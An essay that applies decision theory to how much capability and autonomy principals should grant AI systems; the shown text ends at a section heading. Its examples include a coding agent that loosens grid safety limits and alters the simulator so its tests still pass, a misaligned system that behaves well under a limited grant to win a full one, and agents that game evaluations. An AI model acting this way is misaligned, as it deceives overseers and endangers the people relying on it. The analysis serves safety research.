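# How much capability, compute or autonomy to grant AI systems under risk aversion and uncertainty

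## The choice and the rules for making it

Anyone who trains, deploys or regulates an artificial intelligence (AI) system has to decide how much the system will be able to do, and how much of that it may do unchecked. A developer chooses how much computing power ("compute") to use to train a model. A company that deploys the model chooses which files, accounts and tools it can reach and which of its actions need a person's approval. A government can limit both choices. None of them knows for certain what the system will do with the compute and access it gets. Economics and decision theory (the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain) offer several rules for such choices, which often lead to different decisions.

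In economics, the principal is the party that hands over a task and lives with the results. Here it can be a person, a firm or a society. The grant is what the principal gives the system. It can include capability (the range of outcomes the system can bring about if it tries), compute, information, money and other resources, and autonomy (how far the system may act without a human approving the action first). Capability and autonomy need not go together. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) defines agentic AIs as systems that can take complex actions with little supervision and also have permission to. A very capable system whose every output is checked by a human meets only the first part of that definition.

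The system may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what the principal wants, and the principal may not know what the system can do. These two unknowns interact because the capability that makes a large grant attractive also determines how large the loss would be if the system is misaligned.

Take a firm with an AI system that writes software. The firm can leave it switched off. It can let the system draft changes for engineers to review, which is a limited grant. Or it can hand over the keys to every server and let the system make the changes itself, a full grant. The payoffs, in invented units, are these:

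| Grant | If the AI is aligned | If the AI is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Limited | 10 | −5 |
| Full | 40 | −100 |

The table treats alignment as all or nothing and, for the moment, takes the system's capability as known.

### Expected value and expected utility

Suppose the firm puts the chance of misalignment at 20%. The expected value of a grant is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. This is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7 for the limited grant, 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 100 = 12 for the full grant, and 0 for no grant. A firm that maximises expected value therefore gives the full grant.

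If q is the chance of misalignment, the full grant is worth 40 − 140q and the limited grant is worth 10 − 15q. The two are equal at q = 30/125, or 24%. The full grant is best below 24%, the limited grant is best between 24% and about 67%, and above that the firm should leave the system off. The choice of the full grant therefore holds only if the 20% estimate is less than four percentage points too low, and the chance of misalignment is hard to estimate that precisely.

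Expected utility is the general form of the rule. A utility function u gives each outcome x a number for how much it matters to the principal, and the value of an option A is

EU(A) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

where the p's are the probabilities. The motivation is that an outcome should count in proportion both to how good it is and to how likely it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls this the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, and much of the case for it rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. Anyone whose preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and who never reverses a ranking when the same third gamble is mixed into both options, chooses as if maximising the expectation of some utility function. The theorem doesn't fix the shape of that function, and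 the shape is where risk aversion comes in.

### Risk aversion as a bend in the utility function

A risk-averse principal prefers a sure result to a gamble with the same average result. Within expected utility theory this means a concave utility function: each extra unit of payoff adds less utility than the one before, so a loss hurts more than an equal gain helps. A convenient concave function is the exponential one,

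u(x) = 1 − e^(−ax)

where a is the coefficient of risk aversion. It lets the principal turn any gamble into a certainty equivalent, the sure payoff that would be exactly as good:

CE = −(1/a) × ln(average of e^(−ax))

With a = 0.02, the firm would accept a coin flip that pays 50 on heads only if tails cost it less than about 24, which is cautious but not extreme. The certainty equivalents are then 0 for no grant, about 6.6 for the limited grant and about −30 for the full one. The limited grant's certainty equivalent is only slightly below its expected value of 7 because its outcomes lie close together, while the full grant's is more than 40 below its expected value. The firm prefers the limited grant to the full one at any coefficient above roughly 0.003, and it grants nothing only if the coefficient is above 0.31.

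However, exponential utility never rises above 1, no matter how large the payoff, while it falls without limit as losses grow. If the 40 in the table were 40 billion, a firm with a = 0.02 would still value the full grant at about −20, because a 20% chance of losing 100 would outweigh any prize. The economist Matthew Rabin proved a more general result of this sort in 2000, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. An expected-utility maximiser who would turn down, at every level of wealth, a coin flip between losing $100 and winning $110 must also turn down a coin flip between losing $1,000 and winning any sum at all. A coefficient that describes someone's caution over small bets can therefore give absurd answers over large ones, and grants to AI systems may involve very large bets.

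Concavity also makes the second unknown, the system's capability, matter. Suppose the firm thinks it equally likely that the full-grant payoffs are half the size in the table (20 and −50) or 50% larger (60 and −150). The expected value is still 12, because the two possibilities average to the payoffs in the table, but the certainty equivalent falls from about −30 to about −49. A risk-averse firm therefore has to consider the spread of possible capabilities, not just the best estimate that would be enough for a risk-neutral firm here.

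### Giving the worse outcomes extra weight

Someone can dislike gambles without having a concave utility function. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Lara Buchak compares two coffee drinkers who would both take one cup for certain over a coin flip between none and two. One can't tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but cares more about a guaranteed minimum than about the chance of extra. Expected utility theory has to give both drinkers the same concave function, although only the drinker who can't tolerate a second cup gets less out of it than out of the first cup.

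Clatterbuck and colleagues make a similar point with two coin flips whose payoffs are in units of utility. In the first, heads wins 10 and tails loses 1. In the second, heads wins 1,000,010 and tails loses 1,000,001. Both have an expected utility of 4.5, but hardly anyone would be indifferent between them. A concave utility function can't account for this, because the payoffs are already measured in utility.

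Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility (REU) handles this by adding a third ingredient, a risk function r, to utilities and probabilities. The motivation is that a principal may reasonably care more about what happens in the worse cases than in the better ones. Order the outcomes from worst, x₁, to best, xₙ, and let Pᵢ be the chance of getting xᵢ or something better. Then

REU(A) = u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

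The rule starts with the value of the worst outcome, the minimum the principal is sure to get, and adds the value of each improvement on it, multiplied by a weight r(p) that depends on its probability p. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A risk-avoidant principal has a convex r, such as r(p) = p², which gives unlikely improvements less weight than their probability.

For simplicity, the AI example treats utility as equal to payoff. An 80% chance of alignment gets a weight of 0.64. The limited grant scores −5 + 0.64 × 15 = 4.6 and the full grant −100 + 0.64 × 140 = −10.4, so the firm gives the limited grant. With this r, the full grant stops being best when the chance of misalignment reaches about 13%, down from 24%.

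The theory can accommodate some common choices that no utility function fits. In the Allais paradox, the best-known example, most people choose a sure $1 million over a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most of the same people also choose a 10% chance of $5 million over an 11% chance of $1 million. To allow these choices, Buchak has to give up the separability axioms behind expected utility, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition about mixing in a third gamble. Critics have found that this has several awkward results. A principal who follows REU can make plans and then want to abandon them halfway, and will sometimes refuse free information. Refusing information looks like a real drawback for anyone deciding about AI systems, because so much depends on finding out more.

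### Risk and ambiguity

So far we have taken the 20% as given. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated risk, where numerical probabilities apply, from a deeper uncertainty where they don't, for instance because the event is in some sense unique. For decades it was hard to say what difference this made in practice, because people often bet on unique events and their bets seem to reveal probabilities.

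In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Daniel Ellsberg tested L. J. Savage's axioms of rational choice with two pairs of bets. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. You first choose between winning $100 if a red ball is drawn and winning $100 if a black one is. You then choose between winning on "red or yellow" and winning on "black or yellow". Ellsberg found that people very often choose red in the first pair and "black or yellow" in the second, which are the bets whose odds they know. No probabilities fit both choices, because the first implies that red is likelier than black and the second implies the reverse. Ellsberg's evidence was informal, gathered by asking colleagues and students of the subject, but he reports that an almost identical experiment by John Chipman gave strong support. He also reports that many people, including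 Savage himself, kept their answers after seeing the conflict.

Ellsberg called what these people were avoiding "ambiguity". A probability is more ambiguous when the information behind it is scarcer, less reliable or more conflicting. Signs of ambiguity include wide disagreement between people's expectations and low confidence in their estimates. Ellsberg's examples include the results of research and development and the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent. The firm's 20% could easily be ambiguous too, because it isn't based on a long record of similar systems, and a second competent assessor might have said 5% or 40%.

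### Rules that need no probabilities

If the firm thinks it has no usable probabilities, it can compare the rows of the payoff table directly. The simplest way is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is best.

Maximin: choose the A with the largest minₛ u(A, s)

Here s ranges over the possible states of the world, aligned and misaligned. The reason for using the rule is that it guarantees the principal a result no worse than a certain floor, though critics think the principal gives up far too much for this guarantee. The worst outcomes are 0, −5 and −100, so the firm gives no grant.

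Maximin resembles risk-weighted expected utility with all the weight on the worst outcome. Strangely, it makes a full grant with a 1% chance of losing 100 no better than one with a 99% chance. Buchak rules this out by requiring that an improvement in any possible outcome count for something. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, keeps her requirement but lets the risk function run to infinity instead of stopping at 1. The worst outcome then takes priority over all the others, as in maximin, but better odds still count between options with the same worst outcome.

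Minimax regret starts from a different worry, that of looking back and seeing how much better another choice would have done. The regret of an option in a given state is its shortfall from the best option in that state, and the rule is to keep the largest regret as small as possible:

Minimax regret: choose the A with the smallest maxₛ [best payoff available in s − u(A, s)]

| Grant | Regret if aligned | Regret if misaligned | Largest regret |
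|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Limited | 30 | 5 | 30 |
| Full | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Under minimax regret, the firm gives the limited grant. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommend the rule to elected politicians, who may have to justify their decisions after the fact, and a safety regulator is in much the same position. But the regret of each option depends on which other options are available. Suppose the firm has a fourth option, a reckless grant that pays 150 if the AI is aligned and −900 if it is misaligned. Every rule so far, including minimax regret, rejects it. But it raises the best payoff in the aligned state to 150, so the largest regrets become 150 for no grant, 140 for the limited grant, 110 for the full grant and 900 for the reckless one. The firm therefore switches from the limited grant to the full grant, even though the only change is an added option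 that it rejects.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between optimism and pessimism in 1951. Pick a number α between 0 and 1 for how optimistic the principal is, and score each option by a weighted average of its best and worst payoffs:

H(A) = α × (best payoff) + (1 − α) × (worst payoff)

At α = 0 this is maximin, and at α = 1 only the best case counts. In the example, the firm grants nothing if α is below one third, makes the limited grant if α is between one third and 0.76, and makes the full grant if α is above 0.76. Each threshold is one minus the corresponding threshold in the expected-value calculation (0.76 is 1 − 0.24). With only two states, the degree of optimism enters the calculation exactly as a probability of alignment would, so the principal may not have avoided assigning one.

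With three or more states, the rules can recommend different choices. The blog post *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) gives a short proof of how much information Hurwicz's approach ignores. Suppose one grant ends in disaster in the first of three states, with payoffs (−100, 40, 40), and another ends in disaster in the other two, with payoffs (40, −100, −100). Each grant has the same payoff in the second and third states, so a principal with no probabilities might as well merge those states into one. The payoffs are then (−100, 40) and (40, −100), which differ only in how the states are labelled. Anyone who thinks that labels and how finely the states are divided shouldn't matter must therefore be indifferent between disaster in one state of three and disaster in two. If we add a mild dominance condition, the decision depends only on the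 best and worst outcomes.

The obvious alternative is to treat all the states as equally likely, which philosophers call the principle of insufficient reason. With two states, each has a 50% chance, so the limited grant is worth 2.5 and the full grant −30, and the firm chooses the limited one. Suppose an engineer then points out that a system can be misaligned in three distinct ways, all with the same payoffs. There are now four states, so the chance of misalignment rises to 75% and the value of the limited grant falls to −1.25. The firm now grants nothing, even though nobody has learned anything about the system.

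*Games Against Nature* (Milnor 1951), a RAND Corporation memorandum, studied the axioms behind such criteria, and *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* (Maskin 1979) sets out the results side by side. Two harmless-looking conditions conflict. The first is that splitting a state into substates with the same payoffs should not change the choice. The second is that adding the same amount to every option's payoff in a single state should not change it either. Combined with basic requirements of consistency, symmetry and dominance, the first condition allows only rules that depend on the best and worst cases, and the second allows only the rule that gives every state equal probability. A principal who wants to do without probabilities has to give up one or the other.

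### Between a single number and none

The firm in the example is probably between these two positions. It doesn't trust its 20%, but it doesn't consider every probability from 0 to 100% equally reasonable either. Ellsberg made the same observation about his urn. Maximin, minimax regret and the Hurwicz rule are meant for complete ignorance, and none of them explains people's usual choices, because the two bets in each pair have the same best payoff, worst payoff and largest regret.

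A better fit is to keep a set of probabilities. Say the firm thinks the chance of misalignment lies somewhere between 5% and 40%. One rule for this case is to work out each option's expected utility at every probability in the set and judge the option by the lowest figure:

Γ-maximin: choose the A with the largest minₚ EUₚ(A)

The full grant ranges from 33 down to −16 and the limited grant from 9.25 down to 4, so the firm gives the limited grant, whose lowest value is higher. This rule is much less pessimistic than plain maximin, under which the firm would give nothing. The most favourable estimates in the set still don't affect the choice, and the firm would give the full grant only if it could bring the highest probability in the range below 24%.

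The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a rule, due to Ellsberg among others, in which the principal weights the expected utility at the best estimate by a degree of confidence ϱ, weights the lowest expected utility in the set by 1 − ϱ, and adds the two. With 20% as the best estimate, the full grant scores 12ϱ − 16(1 − ϱ) and the limited grant 7ϱ + 4(1 − ϱ), so the full grant scores higher only when ϱ is above 0.8. This may be the most useful of the formulas for a firm that does face ambiguity, because it uses two things a safety team could plausibly report, an estimate and how far to trust it.

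### What the example leaves out

The firm in the example chooses once, with what it already knows. If it could first learn whether the system is aligned, it would give the full grant if so (an 80% chance) and nothing otherwise, which would raise the expected value from 12 to 32. This potential gain is why it can be worth giving something up to keep a choice open.

Real principals also choose repeatedly. An old argument for maximizing expected value is that it does best in the long run, because good and bad results average out. The argument holds only if the results are independent and the losses are small enough to survive. Copies of one AI model share its flaws, so a firm that gives a full grant to a hundred copies is making something closer to one large bet than a hundred independent ones.

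Decision theorists call problems like this one games against nature, but a misaligned AI system, unlike nature, might have aims and care which rule the principal follows. If behaving well under a limited grant is the way to get a full one, such a system has a reason to behave well while the grant is limited. Its good record is then weaker evidence for the firm of how it would behave under a full grant than it seems. An AI system can also have its own attitude to risk, which affects what it will attempt with a given grant.

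Finally, the payoffs all fall on the principal. The choice can change if customers or the public bear part of the damage. A firm that bears only a quarter of any loss faces −25 instead of −100 and −1.25 instead of −5. If it maximizes expected value, it will give the full grant whenever the chance of misalignment is below about 56%.

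## When added capability lowers expected value

The firm in the last section chose among three fixed grants. In practice capability comes in degrees, because a developer can add more compute and a company can connect another tool. Suppose the firm can pick any level of capability c, in invented units. The AI system brings a benefit of 10√c if it is aligned and does harm of c if it is misaligned. Each extra unit of capability therefore adds less benefit than the one before but the same amount of harm.

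If q is again the chance of misalignment, the expected value is

EV(c) = (1 − q) × 10√c − q × c

At a 20% chance of misalignment, the expected value is 8√c − 0.2c, which peaks at 80 when c = 400. Any further capability lowers the expected value, and above c = 1,600 the firm would do better with no AI. At a 10% chance, the best capability level is c = 2,025, with an expected value of 202.5.

The general rule is to keep adding capability until the expected marginal benefit equals the expected marginal harm:

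(1 − q) × B′(c) = q × H′(c)

B′ and H′ are the benefit and the harm that one more unit adds. In the toy model the rule gives c = 25 × ((1 − q)/q)², so the best level rises with the square of the odds that the system is aligned. If the firm thinks the chance of misalignment, q, is between 5% and 40%, the best c could be anything from 9,025 down to about 56. Underestimating q is worse than overestimating it in this example. A firm that assumes 10% when the truth is 20% picks 2,025 and has an expected loss of 45. A firm that assumes 20% when the truth is 10% picks 400 and still has an expected gain of 140, out of a possible 202.5.

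The peak exists only because harm keeps growing faster than benefit. Suppose the harm can't exceed 1,000, say because the firm goes bankrupt at that point. With a 20% chance of misalignment, every c above 1,225 then has a higher expected value than c = 400, and the firm should add as much capability as it can.

The toy model assumes, without explaining why, that a more capable misaligned system does more harm. Three formal accounts offer explanations, though some prove more than others.

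### Leaving out something that matters

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) starts from the fact that people can rarely write down everything they value. In its model, a human cares about L attributes of the world, and their utility rises with each one. Resources are scarce, so the attributes can't all rise together. The model expresses this limit as C(s) ≤ 0, where s is the state of the world and C also rises with every attribute. The human gives a robot (the paper's word for any AI agent) a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for the true goal that includes only J of the L attributes. The robot then changes the world step by step until the proxy score is as high as resources allow.

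Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The proxy contains only revenue and engagement. Here is what happens if those two start at 1 and the other two at 7 (starting values chosen for easy arithmetic):

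| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Every step raises the proxy score, but from the second row on, each one leaves the designers worse off. This is overoptimisation, which means pursuing a proxy so hard that the true objective gets worse. In this model, capability is how far the robot gets along the path before somebody stops it.

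The main theorem gives the conditions under which this always happens. Loosely, any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or bad, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Then, for any level of utility, however low, complete optimisation ends at or below that level if the omitted attribute's floor is low enough. The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy score among those still acceptable to the human. From there, the robot can score higher by moving a little more from the omitted attribute to one in the proxy. A robot that reaches the highest proxy scores must therefore leave the acceptable states. In the table, the damage is modest only because diversity and well-being can't drop below zero.

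Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the human can still gain from the robot by updating the proxy as the world changes. They define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility it adds per unit of resources it uses, (∂U/∂sᵢ)/(∂C/∂sᵢ). In the example this is 1/(2sᵢ), so the scarcest attributes are the most sensitive. Revenue and engagement are the scarcest at the start, so the proxy that contains them is the right one until all four attributes reach 5. If the human always puts the most sensitive attributes into the proxy, and the robot wastes nothing, true utility rises as long as the world stays close to its state when the proxy was written. The human then writes a new proxy. This requires that the robot not change the world faster than people can react, so the safe amount of capability depends on how often somebody checks.

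The assumption that the robot wastes nothing matters because, without it, the robot might destroy a huge amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, so a human who plans for the worst case will switch it off immediately. Under maximin, the firm should do the same.

Another remedy is to make the robot hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. But the robot would need a complete list of those attributes, and the problem arose because nobody could write one. Combining the two remedies works best in theory. In each round, the proxy contains the most sensitive and least sensitive attributes while the robot holds the rest constant. The world then converges to the best possible state, which in the example is 5 of each attribute.

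### Catastrophe from competence

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that the worst outcomes come from an AI's competence, though clumsy systems cause accidents too. The paper studies consequentialist objectives, which score an agent by the outcomes it brings about. Other objectives score the actions themselves, for instance by how closely they match what a human did. Consequentialist objectives are attractive because a developer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. But they also let a capable agent reach a high score in ways that nobody considered.

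The argument compares a contemporary value with a primordial value. The contemporary value is the best expected result of a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that uses no information about the environment or about what the designer wants. A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network falls over and stays down, which is useless but harmless, so Marklund and colleagues think of this as the value of the world before any AI. The primordial value is the expected result when a perfect optimiser pursues a goal that contains no information about what the designer wants. A superintelligent robot that maximised some random function of its camera images might change the world beyond recognition. In the cases they have in mind, the primordial value is close to zero and the contemporary value is well above it. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold between the two.

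One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. An agent that acts at random would do little damage, because its changes would rarely be accepted. A very capable agent scored on keeping outages low and passing simulation tests could loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. This would reduce the number of outages but increase the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

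The example relies on somebody reviewing the changes. An incompetent agent with access to every server could do a lot of damage by accident, so incompetence is only safe when the agent's access is limited or when random actions are unlikely to break the environment.

Their first theorem says how much a designer would have to tell a perfect optimiser to keep it above the safety threshold:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ v)

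I(r*; r̂) is the information, in bits, that the proxy r̂ carries about the true objective r*. V† is the safety threshold, and v is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how much two coin flips with success rates V† and v differ. p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, meaning the average chance that a capable agent could bring that outcome about if it tried. Intuitively, the proxy has to distinguish safe outcomes from many bad ones, and it has to identify many safe outcomes because any particular one may be unreachable.

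The number of bits required depends on the inputs. With V† = 0.5 and v = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the designer needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or roughly 290 megabytes, which isn't prohibitive. Marklund and colleagues get a far larger figure because they assume terabytes for a single outcome and perhaps millions or billions of fallbacks. But D grows only with the logarithm of 1/v, so safe outcomes would have to be almost inconceivably rare for D to reach terabytes. They may be that rare if an outcome is a long record of everything an agent will ever observe, but nobody has measured this.

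The theorem also treats the value of each outcome as independent of the others, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about a similar blackout. A second theorem lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. Marklund and colleagues think this helps little, because similar outcomes tend to be about equally attainable. That conclusion seems hasty, because the bound depends on the most attainable group. Almost any capable agent could bring about the group of outcomes in which it does nothing and the operators run the grid as before. In that case p is close to 1 and the huge multiplier disappears.

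The third theorem is the most useful for anyone who has to decide on a grant. Marklund and colleagues call it Goldilocks' Law. It says that a suitably limited agent can do better than the contemporary value even with a very poor proxy. The limit works as follows. Let P₀ be a random choice among the best uninformed policies. The agent picks a probability distribution P over policies to maximise

λ × (expected proxy reward under P) − D(P ‖ P₀)

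The second term is a penalty for moving away from P₀, and λ is the optimisation pressure. At λ = 0 the agent follows P₀ and achieves the contemporary value. As λ rises, it uses more of its knowledge of the environment to pursue the proxy. It multiplies the starting probability of each policy by e^(λ × the policy's expected proxy reward) and rescales the results to add up to 1. By the theorem, for any budget of bits, however small, there is a proxy within the budget and a λ above zero at which the expected true value exceeds the contemporary value. The theorem requires only that some of the best uninformed policies might really be better than others.

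The proof uses a proxy equal to η times the true reward plus random noise. A small η keeps the information within the budget. As λ starts to rise from zero, the noise is as likely to raise the scores of bad policies as good ones, so its effect cancels out on average and the signal's effect remains. The true value therefore rises at a rate of η times the average variance in true value among the starting policies. Suppose one policy is worth 1 and another 0, and nobody can tell which is which, so the variance is 0.25. With η = 0.1, the expected value rises from 0.5 at an initial rate of 0.025 per unit of λ.

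This proof shows that a good limit exists, but not how large the gain is or how to find the right λ. It also assumes the most favourable kind of proxy error. A proxy that counts outages or leaves out well-being errs systematically, so its errors may not cancel out. The constraint limits how far behaviour departs from a harmless starting point, which is different from capping compute. Marklund and colleagues mention keeping a language model close to its original version during later training and stopping training early as practical counterparts. The next section looks at how well such limits work.

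Later in the year, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, replaced both reference values. The baseline value is what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is the value of a very simple course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η (a new use of the letter) if

V ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value)

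Measuring a catastrophe by how far value falls from a baseline toward the orthogonal value distinguishes a robot that knocks over a vase from one that undoes what people have built. In a small grid world where the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, a result of 3.9 is halfway between them and so catastrophic to degree one half. More than half of the 7.8 comes from the good state people have already created and the rest from their future improvements, so a robot that lowers the value to 3.9 has undone some of what they built. Marklund and colleagues also give an example from the building game Minecraft, in which a designer wants a city and has a phobia of spiders. A random arrangement of blocks contains no city, but it is also very unlikely to contain giant spider-shaped buildings. A misaligned agent is therefore much less bad than a malicious one.

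If the worst misalignment can do is wipe out the baseline, harm has a ceiling. In the toy model, that ceiling was a reason to add as much capability as possible. The same conclusion doesn't follow in the argument from competence, because the chance of disaster there isn't fixed at 20%. If the proxy contains too little information, the expected result of a sufficiently capable agent is catastrophic, with no large chance of success to offset it.

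### Unmeasured qualities and the capability trap

The agent in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) cares somewhat about the real goal, whereas in both accounts so far it cares only about its proxy. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing what the principal wanted. In the paper's model, a task has N qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, and the evaluation covers only K of them. The agent divides a fixed budget of effort among all N. It gives each quality a fraction of the weight the principal does, plus extra weight if the quality counts toward its score. Wang and Huang adapt a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom about workers who neglect the parts of a job that are hard to measure. They prove that the agent never puts more than the ideal effort into an untested quality and usually puts in less, so the overall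 result falls short of the best possible.

An agent can fall short of the best result without doing harm. For example, an agent might divide its effort between two equally important qualities, only one of which is tested. Suppose each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, and the agent gives the untested quality half the weight of the tested one. With 100 units of effort, it spends 80 on the tested quality and 20 on the other, for a total of 13.4, compared with 14.1 for an even split. With 200 units, the total rises to 19.0. The agent wastes some of its effort, but the principal still gains from every increase in capability.

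Adding tools makes an agent harder to evaluate. Each tool adds at least one quality to check, such as whether the agent used it correctly, and so does each pair of tools that interact. With T tools, of which a share α of the pairs interact, there are at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 qualities. If half the pairs interact, 20 tools bring 115 qualities, 40 tools bring 430 and 80 tools bring 1,660. If the developer can run only five tests per tool, the share of qualities tested drops from 87% to 47% to 24%. Wang and Huang prove that this share tends to zero whenever the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. They consider this the normal case, because connecting each new tool takes about the same effort, while testing it against all the others takes more and more.

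They also claim that the distortion grows without limit as coverage falls, but their proof doesn't establish this. If we extend the example above to many equal qualities, the loss is about 5% when tests cover half of them and about 0.5% when tests cover 1%, because their agent divides its effort sensibly among the untested qualities. Their objection to using one overall score, that a single number covers only one dimension of quality, is also weak. The principal's own objective in the model is a single number, a weighted sum of all the qualities, and a score that matched it would remove the distortion completely, though such a score would be hard to build.

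Wang and Huang conjecture that more capability can leave the principal worse off, which they call the "capability trap". Below some threshold of capability, the agent takes the evaluation as it is and spends all its effort on the task. Above the threshold, extra effort on the task brings diminishing returns, so the agent does better by spending some of its effort on making its work harder to evaluate. Just above the threshold, the principal's welfare may fall as capability rises. They say they can't call this a theorem because it assumes that evaluation gets no better, and possibly worse, as agents become more capable, which they find plausible but not undeniable. They also haven't verified in general that the net benefit of manipulation changes in a consistent direction as capability grows, which a proof of the threshold would need. Testing the conjecture would take an agent capable enough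 to manipulate its evaluation in this way.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem and all of Marklund and colleagues' results assume that people fix the objective in advance. Real developers revise objectives, and users interrupt systems that misbehave. In the toy model, if people notice misalignment in time to prevent half the harm, the best c at a 20% chance of misalignment rises from 400 to 1,600. Correction during use is therefore very valuable, but it depends on people noticing in time and on the system leaving them able to intervene.

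The models also assume near-perfect optimisation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot eventually pushes the proxy as high as it can go, and Marklund and colleagues' agent knows its environment completely. In practice, developers often train a system and then deploy it without further learning. Marklund and colleagues accept that such a system isn't explicitly maximising anything while in use, and leave open when it might behave as if it were. Systems that optimise weakly may still be on the rising part of the curve, in which case we can't infer much from their good results about where the peak is.

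In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, harm arises because the attributes compete for scarce resources, but a capable AI might create more resources. If the limit in the recommender example rises from 100 to 400, even complete overoptimisation ends with a utility of 28.3, above the starting 16. Utility in that example is a simple sum, so a large amount of one attribute can make up for having none of another. More gold would not have helped King Midas, whose story the paper retells, because gold cannot replace food.

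In the model in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), giving misaligned AI agents more computing capacity can lower output. Firms give capacity to agents that value both the firm's profit and a proxy score, and the agents may divert some of it to an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without doing the work. As they divert more, useful AI work becomes scarce and wages fall, so the next unit of useful work earns more, which gives the agents a reason to return to it. However, diversion also raises the risk of a loss that hits all firms. This risk encourages more diversion because it cuts expected profits but leaves the agents' scores unchanged. If this encouragement to divert is strong enough, each added unit of capacity causes more than one unit of extra diversion, and output falls. With one set of parameters, the economy can settle with agents diverting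 either about 3% or about 87% of capacity.

In this model, an agent's behaviour can change as its capacity grows, even though its aims stay the same. An agent diverts nothing if the weight it gives to the score is below a cut-off, and that cut-off is lower at higher capacities. With Pinter's parameters, the cut-off is 0.020 at a capacity of 1 and about 0.011 at a capacity of 2. An agent with a weight of 0.015 would therefore do only useful work at a capacity of 1 but start diverting at a capacity of 2, so a good record at low capacity doesn't show that its aims are sound.

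Pinter finds that firms can invest too much in AI capacity because each ignores its own effect on the common risk, and that a small coordinated cut can then make people better off. With two industries, the result can reverse. In one example, more AI capacity in the device industry makes software relatively scarce, which raises its price and draws the software industry's agents back to useful work. Total diversion falls, so the market had invested too little. Pinter also asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values. Their central answers imply little diversion for now, but he treats this exercise as exploratory, so it is weak evidence.

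### Whether abler systems understand better

Marklund and colleagues' theorems also assume that the agent keeps pursuing the proxy it started with, however much it learns about the world and the people in it. Many researchers doubt that the danger is as great as such models suggest. Marklund and colleagues list several, including Melanie Mitchell, who gave a 2024 talk on the "dumb superintelligence" myth. An agent able to run a power grid would presumably understand that its operators don't want a blackout. If its objective is to do what they intend, understanding their intentions better should make it behave better.

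The usual reply is that an agent can understand a wish without acting on it. The agent could know that the operators fear a blackout and still loosen the safety limits, if its training rewarded a low outage count. The disagreement is therefore largely about which aims training produces. Capability reduces misalignment if systems aim to do what people mean, but if they aim to score well, it mostly helps them find better ways to score.

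Some formal work allows for the optimistic case. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) finds that if AI systems' preferred actions get closer to the principal's as the systems become more capable, the best limit on their actions never tightens. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) points out that a more capable agent also faces different problems. A somewhat misaligned agent may be worth using if its reach gives access to better problems, though the opposite can also happen.

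In the toy model, whether more capability keeps raising expected value depends on how fast the chance of misalignment falls. Each case below again starts from a 20% chance at c = 400. If the chance halves each time capability quadruples, expected harm grows no faster than expected benefit. The expected value is then 6√c − 40, which keeps rising with capability, so no level is best. If the chance halves only with each sixteenfold increase in capability, expected value peaks at about c = 2,370. If the chance doubles with each quadrupling, the peak falls to about c = 232.

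## Limiting how hard an AI optimises and how much compute it uses

According to Marklund and colleagues' Goldilocks' Law, a little optimisation can do good even when the proxy is poor. To use this, a developer needs a way to control how hard the AI optimises and some idea of how hard it should. The quantilizer is the cleanest method in theory, and some methods that developers already use work in nearly the same way.

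### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

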